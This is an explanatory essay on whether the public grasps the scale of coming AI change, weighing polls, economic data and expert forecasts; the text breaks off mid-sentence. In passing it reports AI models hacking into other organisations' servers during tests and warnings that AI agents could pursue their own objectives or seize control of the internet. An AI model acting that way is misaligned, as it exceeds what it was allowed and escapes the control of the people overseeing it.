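# Public awareness of the scale of AI change, and why it is little discussed

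## What the public is said to be missing

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) believe the public does not see how large a change the technology may bring. They argue that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do at least most of the mental work people do, could arrive within a few years, and that most people neither expect this nor talk about it. They blame ignorance of computers, a failure of imagination, a feeling that nobody can do anything about it, or social pressure to keep quiet. Critics reply that ordinary people have seen little change in their own lives, so it is sensible of them not to expect a large one. Pollsters, psychologists and economists can test these claims, because they concern what people know, expect, feel and do. Most of the testing so far has happened in the United States.

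### An old complaint

The complaint is about as old as the digital computer. Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, listed the objections he expected to the idea of thinking machines. He called one of them the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it "affects most of us who think about it at all". He expected it to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not bother to refute the objection, and thought consolation would be more appropriate.

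A few pages later Turing gave another reason for disbelief. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines are like that by nature. He recalled that a few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of digital computers, people were often incredulous if told what the machines could do but not how they worked. More information might correct that kind of generalisation, but it would do little if his earlier explanation was right and people would rather not know. Turing offered no evidence for either explanation, and he was writing about whether machines could think, not about their effects on jobs or elections. He came closer to the modern warnings in 1951, when he predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. Within a decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning that people would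 be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, as ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts.

Stephen Hawking, writing in The Independent in 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, later complained more about inaction than ignorance. They asked whether, if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, we would just tell it to call when it got here. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, returned to the complaint about ignorance in a 2024 essay. He claimed that a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, could see what was coming, and he compared them with the few who understood early in 2020 what the exponential spread of Covid implied. Fortune (2025) noted that he counted himself among the few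 hundred.

The best-known recent statement comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen," he said. "It sounds crazy, and people just don't believe it." It is unclear whom he meant by "them", because the lines just before the quotation mention lawmakers who do not get it, chief executives who are afraid to talk about it and workers who will not realise the risk until it hits. He also described people as both unaware of the forecast and unconvinced by it, though a person has to have heard a forecast to disbelieve it. The Axios reporters themselves added that most Americans pay little attention, but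 neither they nor Amodei cited a poll.

Matt Shumer, who heads a small AI company, reached a far larger audience in February 2026. Two days after he posted his essay on X, the site's view counter, which is not always reliable, showed 73 million views, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the present to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric. About three weeks later, he wrote, everything had changed. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase, before something much bigger than Covid. His evidence came mostly from his own work, where he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it finished and tested. He wrote that other professions were about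 to go through what programmers just had, and that the gap between public perception and reality was dangerous because it stopped people from preparing.

Much of Shumer's argument rests on the comparison with Covid. The comparison shows that a calm public is no proof of safety, because when a quantity keeps doubling, most people don't notice until late. But Shumer picked a case in which the alarmed minority was right, and a false alarm feels much the same in its early weeks to the people experiencing it. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that borrowed his opening words, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI can do long and complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and most of his other conclusions irresponsible.

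Early in 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a rough estimate of the gap. He wrote that AI agents had taken over most of his coding within weeks. He expected that something similar was happening to more than a tenth of engineers, while awareness in the general population "feels well into low single digit percent". He had not measured either figure. In September 2026, Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that an Anthropic researcher had quit, saying the industry itself had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of its rush. Days later, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, ABC News reported. He warned that without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months.

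### The change they mean

The predicted changes range from lost office jobs and faster science to machines that escape human control. The forecasts all assume that AI is improving quickly, and the Remote Labor Index gives a fair idea of how quickly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis; the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges then compared each AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to figures published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better models account for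 only part of that rise. The July agents worked with a second AI that inspected each job critically and sent it back for repair, and the top scorer could spend up to $150 per project while its rivals had $50, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The best model also still fails on more than half of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Even so, people who warn that the public is not paying attention have in mind changes like this sixteenfold rise in thirteen months.

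### Six claims in one

"The public doesn't get it" bundles together at least six claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. People have not heard of AI, or do not know roughly what it can do. They lack awareness.
2. They expect too little change, or expect it too late. The scale they perceive is too small.
3. They do not worry about it.
4. They rank it low against other issues. It has little salience, meaning that it does not readily come to mind when they think about what matters.
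5. They do not talk about it.
6. They do not act, whether by voting on it, writing to a politician, saving money or changing their plans for work.

Five of these concern the present, so researchers can in principle check them. Whether people expect too little change is harder to check because the answer depends on the future. Researchers usually compare the public's forecasts with those of experts instead, but this comparison is only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

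The items on this list don't necessarily lead to one another, although the Axios reporters treated them as if they did when they described Americans as unaware and therefore inattentive. A school secretary in Ohio, for example, might tell a pollster that she is "very" concerned about AI, and mean it, because she has seen the fake videos and thinks her daughter's job at an insurance office will be gone in five years. Asked for the most important problem facing the country, she might say the cost of living, because her rent went up in the spring. At dinner that week, her family might talk about the rent and her mother's hip without mentioning AI. She might never have written to her congressman about it, and not know what to ask for. A newspaper could quote her correctly and report either that Americans are alarmed about AI or that they don't care, depending on which of her two answers it used.

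Conversely, some people see the scale of the change and act on it, apparently without much worry. Shumer describes the managing partner of a large law firm who spends hours a day using AI and expects it to do most of his work before long, but is not panicking.

### Four explanations

Shumer's main explanation is that people don't know what current AI can do. He says some tried a chatbot in 2023, found that it made things up, and stopped looking, while others use a free version that he estimates is more than a year behind the paid one. If he is right, people who understand AI better, or who use the best systems for real work, should expect more change, and sooner, than otherwise similar people do.

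A well-informed person can still fail to imagine how much AI will change. Amodei's remark that "it sounds crazy" suggests this explanation, as does Turing's example of an observer who has seen thousands of machines and generalises from them. If the explanation is right, people who know the facts are likely to keep guessing too low, especially when growth is fast or the outcome is unlike anything they have experienced.

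Another possible explanation is powerlessness. Shumer told his readers that even he had almost no influence over what was coming, and that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies were deciding it. Amodei told Axios that nobody can step in front of the train and stop it, though he thought people could still steer it a few degrees. Someone who feels powerless may sensibly decide to think about other things, and Turing's "heads in the sand" objection also fits this explanation. If powerlessness is the cause, worry should be common while talk and action stay rare, and offering people a step they believe would work should lead to more talk and action.

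Shumer himself is also the best example of social silence. He admitted that he kept giving the people in his life "the polite, cocktail-party version" because the honest one made him sound as if he had lost his mind. The chief executives who told Axios of their fears only in private were doing something similar, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people wait for a signal that makes alarm respectable. On this account, people privately care more than they think their neighbours do, and they can be expected to speak up once they learn that others are also concerned, or once somebody else speaks first.

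All four explanations can be true at once, even of the same person. Ignorance and weak imagination would explain why some people expect little change from AI, while powerlessness and social silence would explain why people who expect a lot of change don't talk about it. If most people already worry, teaching them how neural networks work is unlikely to get them talking.

### Perhaps the public is right

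All four explanations start from the assumption that the public has made a mistake. A number of writers think that it hasn't.

According to *Things Aren't Changing That Fast* (2026), dentists, plumbers and high school teachers usually say AI hasn't changed their jobs much. Software engineers are an exception. They are perhaps 1% of the workforce, but they and their investors do most of the talking about AI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, came to a similar view after a few weeks away for his wedding, when he had used AI for searches and for a pretty seating chart. In September 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that AI was still "a rounding error in everyday life". He noted that many people had heard that an OpenAI system had broken into another company's servers, but did not know what to make of it. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, argues more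 bluntly that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems.

Economic data give this view some support. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasted this finding with the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By then Amodei had begun to change his message on jobs, as Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the broader theory that even a very important technology takes decades to spread through an economy.

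Some critics also distrust those giving the warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies stand to gain from calling their own products dangerous. O'Sullivan (2025) argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that such warnings support the companies' claim to be in charge, because they present superintelligence as inevitable and its makers as the only ones who can keep it safe. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does little to settle whether the warnings are true. A company can profit from a true warning, and researchers who resign to give one don't obviously profit.

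The calm side has the stronger argument about the present but has shown much less about the future. McCrory's finding covers the period up to mid-2026, while Amodei's May 2025 forecast runs to 2030, so the forecast looks worse than it did but has not yet failed. Lambert himself thinks that AI is, or will quickly be, as fundamental to knowledge work as electricity. Someone who judged Covid in February 2020 by the view from their window would have described the street accurately but not foreseen how much it would soon change.

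The calm view can be tested against the four explanations. If people are quiet because they have considered AI change and judged it to be small, they should also be calm in private, and concern should rise mainly among those whose own work AI has changed. Widespread private worry combined with public silence would be evidence against the calm view.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A poll records how people answer a particular question in a particular week. If pollsters draw the sample at random from the whole population, the result estimates that population's answer within a known margin. For a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or roughly 3 percentage points for an even split among 1,000 people. For the difference between two such polls, the margin is over 4 points, so a rise of 3 points from spring to autumn may be only sampling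 error. This margin does not apply to opt-in panels, which anyone may join, and people who sign up for online surveys may well be more comfortable with computers than other people are.

Wording matters at least as much as sampling. Asking "How concerned are you about AI?" prompts respondents to think about AI, so the answers give some indication of worry but almost none of salience. A better way to measure salience is to ask an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, and count how many people mention AI. Questions about behaviour are also unreliable, since people misremember how often they discussed something, and some will falsely claim to have written to Congress. Polls are also poor at establishing causes. If heavy users of AI expect more change, using it may have led them to expect change, or they may have started using it because they already expected change.

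Experiments test causes by randomly assigning people to read, for example, either a description of a specific future with AI or a neutral text, and then asking both groups the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond the margin of error comes from the text. But the conditions are artificial. Participants read attentively because they are paid to, they answer minutes later, and few studies check whether the effect lasts until the following month. An experiment can show that a cause can have an effect without showing how much it explains why people rarely discuss AI in everyday life.

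Field studies record what people search for, what comes up in conversation, or who speaks at a meeting. They don't rely on memory or a laboratory setting, and they are the most direct way to test whether people talk and act. But many things vary at once in a real office or town, so the cause usually remains uncertain unless the researcher can randomise something there too. Much of the best field research on silence also concerns other subjects, and its findings may not apply to AI.

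A before-and-after comparison measures whether opinion changed around an event, such as the warnings of September 2026. Unlike an experiment, it captures a real event at full scale, but it can't separate that event's effect from the effects of others around the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in July that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August. If worry rose between June and October, the cause could be the warnings, the hacking cases or a bad month for jobs. Comparing people who heard the warnings with people who did not helps less than it seems to, because people who follow such news already differed from those who don't. Interviewing the same people both times removes chance differences between two samples, but it still doesn't show which event changed their opinions.

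## Polls on awareness and worry

Nearly every American adult has heard of AI, about half have heard a lot about it, and far more are mainly worried than mainly excited. Two of the six claims are therefore wrong about the United States as a whole, namely that people have not heard of AI and that they don't worry about it. It is harder to tell whether people worry about advanced AI or about something more familiar, such as their personal data or their electricity bill.

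### What people have heard

One of the longest runs of comparable figures comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington. It surveys a standing panel recruited at random, mostly by post. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, and found that 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot. In 2022 the figures were 85% and 26%. The share who had heard a lot grew by seven points a year until 2025 and then by only one, but the last change is not quite comparable with the earlier ones because Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026.

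People mean different things by "a lot". The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania offered five answers where Pew offered three. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 23% of adults had heard "a great deal" about AI, 20% "a lot", 34% "a moderate amount", 19% "a little" and 5% "nothing at all". Young adults were three times as likely as people over 64 to have heard a great deal.

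In the same February survey, Pew Research Center asked for the first time what technology comes to mind when people think of AI, and let them answer in their own words. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as "The Terminator", 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or language models. Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a technology. Pew's chart included only categories that reached 3%, and none was for AI agents, the systems that work alone for hours and so impressed Shumer. Some people who answered with a chatbot's brand name may have had an agent in mind, though.

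The polls provide little evidence on the other half of awareness, knowing roughly what AI can do. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, but people are poor judges of their own knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. Gallup also asked people to compare AI with humans at particular tasks. On every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, Americans on the whole still thought AI did worse, but the share who thought so fell by seven percentage points for driving a car and by five for medical advice.

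Karpathy's very low guess about public awareness and Pew's 96% can both be true, because he had coding agents in mind and none of these pollsters asked about those. The public does have some awareness of how fast AI is developing, however. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026 a slight majority of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

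### Worry since 2021

Pew's main question on worry is whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew swaps the order of the first two answers for some respondents, so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't skew the total (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, with 3,488 adults and a margin of error of 1.8 points. In the full results, published in August, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

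In November 2021, only 37% were mainly concerned. Pew worded the question differently then, with a one-sentence definition and a reference to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but this probably made little difference, since 38% gave the same answer to the current wording in December 2022. By early August 2023, after ChatGPT's first months, the figure was 52%. It has since been 51%, 50% and 52%. The rise took less than eight months and ended three years ago. The figure has hardly moved since, while AI systems have gone from writing passable essays to finishing paid freelance projects.

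Some people have become more worried since 2023, even though the overall share who are mainly concerned has held steady. The question measures how many people lean towards concern, not how strongly they feel it, so the total doesn't change when a mildly uneasy person becomes frightened. The total also hides opposite shifts among age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who are mainly concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Young adults, who say they know the most about AI, used to be the least concerned age group but no longer are. Margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but sampling error alone can't explain changes of 12 or 13 points.

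Other pollsters ask whether AI does more harm than good, rather than how people feel about it, and their results have changed more. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and that share was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026. Both series became much more negative between 2025 and 2026, while Pew's rose by two points. Perhaps people who already felt uneasy decided that AI was doing harm. Jobs may be part of the reason. Pew Research Center found that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in one year.

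Until recently, party made almost no difference to concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* showed that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned in June 2025. A year later, the figures were 49% and 56%. Rutgers University found a much larger shift on a different question, whether people have confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans did. By August 2026, this had reversed to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the overall figure barely changed, at 46%. A new Republican president who opposes slowing AI down took office between the two surveys. Some people now probably take their view of AI from their party. If so, their answers are weaker evidence of what they have noticed about the technology.

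### How wording moves the numbers

Max Roser, who founded the research publication Our World in Data, compared five recent American surveys on AI to find out how much the results depend on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) includes only surveys with probability samples. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos use panels they recruited at random, and Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers. All five found more negative than positive views, but the negative share varied considerably. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October 2026, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good".

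Much of the variation comes from whether people can choose a middle answer. A September 2026 CNN poll, which Roser did not include, offered no middle answer. The pollster SSRS questioned 1,206 adults on 16 and 17 September (김, *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, 2026). Three-quarters said that AI's rapid growth left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited (The Yeshiva World, *AI ANXIETY*, 2026), and 25% were more hopeful (News Radio 1410, *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth*, 2026), which together make 100%. Quinnipiac's harm question, in its September release, has no middle answer either (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

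| Poll (2026) | Choice | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and SSRS, September | More fearful and concerned, or more hopeful and excited | 75% | none | 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% | none | 34% |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm, more good, or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
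| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Effect on the US over ten years: negative, positive or equal | 39% | 35% | 18% |

A news report could therefore accurately say that either 39% or 75% of Americans take a negative view of AI. The CNN and Pew results are closer than they look. If everyone in Pew's middle group had to choose a side and about three in five chose concern, Pew's 52% would also rise to roughly 75%. This comparison is rough because the polls were three months apart and worded differently, but it suggests that many people in the middle are mildly worried.

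The numbers are higher still when polls ask about worry and excitement separately. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents must have been both.

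The name that pollsters give the technology may also affect the answers, since people may judge a familiar product more kindly than AI in general. In December 2025, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. 41% said good and 40% said bad (Napolitan News Service, 2025), compared with 48% and 28% five months earlier. No second group was asked the same question without the words "like ChatGPT", so we can't tell how much the name affected the answers.

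Roser left out opt-in panels because their results can be badly wrong. His example is an opt-in poll that asked whether the Holocaust is a myth, and one in five of the under-30s who answered said yes. Only 3% of that age group did so when Pew put the question to its random panel. Some people join survey sites for the rewards and click through without reading, and others answer as a joke. Such answers distort the figure for a rare view more than for one that half the country holds, because a few careless respondents can multiply a small percentage.

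Pollsters who use opt-in panels try to make their samples match the population by weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily than others. CBS News and YouGov weighted a sample of 2,064 adults in May by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election (CBS News, 2026). Weighting by education corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, but it can't correct for those graduates being more at ease with computers than other graduates.

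Weighting also makes the margin of error larger, even in a good sample. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 1,320 respondents. The centre reports that weighting multiplied the variance by 1.67 (the design effect), so the true margin is $2.7 \times \sqrt{1.67} \approx 3.5$ points.

In July 2026, HarrisX found that 56% of 2,011 registered voters viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). Four months earlier, an NBC News poll found that only 26% of voters had a favourable view and 46% a negative one (The Washington Times, 2026). In April, a Fox News poll put the unfavourable share at 54% (Fox News, 2026, *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*). Opinion is unlikely to have swung that far by July and back again by September. It is reasonable to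 discount the HarrisX result as an outlier, because five probability samples contradict it.

### Too fast, and a threat to survival

Two of the most quoted figures from autumn 2026 seem to show that the public shares the worries of the people warning about AI. The first comes from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI in the United States is developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it is too fast. The pollsters questioned 2,140 adults from a random panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

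Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September. In a Fox News poll in January, 59% said AI was moving "too quickly", 33% said the pace was right and 6% said "too slowly", according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said it was moving too fast, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported.

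Someone may think AI is developing too fast because regulators are behind, or because they worry about job prospects for a son who has just started a degree in graphic design. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture driverless trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night. He worried mainly about jobs, including his own. About eight in ten adults in that poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The poll doesn't show which of these two concerns led 64% to say AI is developing too fast.

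The other figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll of 30 September. Interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%, while 11% were not concerned at all. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten the survival of humanity. That is probably right, but it is a weak belief. The question is about what future systems "could potentially" do, and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned. The answers don't show how likely people think the threat is, or how soon they expect it.

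The figure was much lower in a March 2026 poll. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology "will" cause the end of the human race, and only 14% were very concerned. The question did not mention AI, "will" is much stronger than "could potentially", YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and the September warnings came between the two polls. Any of these could explain part of the 32-point gap. In the same poll, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, so respondents clearly distinguished the end of the human race from lesser harms.

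CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

### What the answers can hide

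Some respondents agree with almost anything, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of a reason to disagree and feels more polite. A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 suggests that this may be a problem for AI polls. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69.5% agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones. These shares add up to 121.2%, so at least 21% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have meant what they said, since both statements can be true.

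However, automatic agreement can't explain most of the worry. In July 2026, 61% of the 1,690 adults surveyed for Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI. But 59% disagreed that AI was having a positive impact on society, and people who agree with every statement would have agreed with that one too. Pew's respondents must choose between opposites instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and the worried still outnumber the excited by more than five to one.

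People may also have no opinion until the pollster calls, and make one up. The usual test is to ask the same people again, because invented answers should bear little relation to each other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 perfect agreement. Their answers about how often they had used AI in the past month were about as stable, with a correlation of 0.66, and those concern a matter of fact, though one that can change between interviews. The 0.64 may slightly overstate how stable opinions are, because it covers only the 1,089 people who had an opinion both times and leaves out those who were unsure, who are the most likely to make up an answer.

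Most people seem to have settled feelings about AI, but their views on what to do about it shift more easily. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg waves, while the change in the share expecting a negative effect on the country was within the margin of error. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when respondents were offered safety standards as an alternative.

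The most serious difficulty is that people can worry about AI without worrying about advanced AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years, covering some areas in spring and others in summer. Respondents were most negative about personal privacy, where 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one, followed by children's safety online (61% negative) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. None of the 13 areas was about people losing control of AI, so someone who feared that most could not report it. Worries about AI also include electricity. RealClearPolling described a poll in which 29% named higher power costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

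In the most direct question, asked by Quinnipiac in September, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% may also worry about autonomous AI, since they were only asked which concerned them more. Misuse is also a significant danger, and it grows as AI becomes more capable. But at most about a third of Americans put first the fear Amodei raised that month, that AI agents could seize control of the internet.

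Few pollsters describe advanced AI before asking about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on it, did so in October 2025 in a poll on expert-level and superhuman AI. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). So people do not dismiss the idea once they hear it. But someone who gives an opinion about superhuman AI a minute after reading a definition may not have had one before.

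People can also worry about AI without expecting it to change their lives much. In an Economist/YouGov poll from around the end of May, only 19% of Americans expected AI to affect their own lives a great deal, while 38% expected little or no effect (YouGov, 2026). When YouGov (2026) let people choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, the most common choice was "cautious", a fairly mild word, at 54%, compared with 47% for "concerned" and 38% for "skeptical".

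In Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI harming the economy seventh, both ahead of the death of a loved one (Tangermann, 2026, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*). Hardly anyone would consider a corrupted election worse than losing a parent, so people probably used the question to say what is going wrong with the country. Some of the worry in other polls may be the same kind of disapproval.

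Even so, the polls count against the view that people are quiet about AI because they have thought about it and are calm. Pew's respondents mostly answer online, with no interviewer to impress, and half say they are more concerned than excited about AI.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. In the median country 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Awareness was also lower abroad. In the median country 34% had heard a lot about AI. Ipsos asks in its yearly international survey whether AI products make people nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. It has found a similar pattern, with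 English-speaking countries among the most nervous and much of Asia among the most excited.

Small differences between countries mean little because "concerned" does not translate exactly and the online samples in poorer countries overrepresent educated city-dwellers. The 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea is too wide for these problems to explain. South Koreans use much the same chatbots and read about the same companies, so the technology alone can't explain how worried Americans are.

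## Public forecasts compared with expert forecasts

People can worry about AI and still underestimate it. In the main study comparing public and expert forecasts, the public expects smaller and later changes than the experts do. However, the public is more pessimistic about jobs. The experts' forecasts are also an uncertain standard, because AI has recently improved faster than many of them predicted.

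### How big a technology

The main study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and researchers at think tanks. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that these four groups of experts gave similar answers in the first rounds. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

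In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The answers use a ten-level scale that Nate Silver, an American statistician, devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Each person spreads probabilities over the levels, which gives an expected level for that person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these averages for people who answered both times:

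| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most. In 2025 they were slightly closer to the public than to the experts, but nine months later they were much closer to the experts. Their most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The public's average rose by 0.07, which is small enough to be noise. About three-quarters of individual experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

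The gap of 0.8 levels between experts and the public is wide, since a single level separates credit cards from electricity. But the public's score of 7.25 still means that the average person expects AI to matter more than credit cards within 14 years, which they would not expect if they thought AI was a fad.

The experts are cautious compared with the people giving the warnings, such as Amodei and Shumer, who could fairly complain that LEAP's experts don't grasp the scale of the change either. LEAP defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

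### The eight-hour task

The widest disagreement in the eighth round was about a test of AI agents from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents software tasks that it has also given to skilled people, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 80% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed four times in five. The agent is usually several times faster than the person.

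When the round opened, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. LEAP asked how long it would be by the end of 2026, and in what year it would reach 8 hours. These forecasts can be turned into growth rates. If the horizon grows from $H_0$ to $H$ in time $t$ at a steady rate, it doubles every

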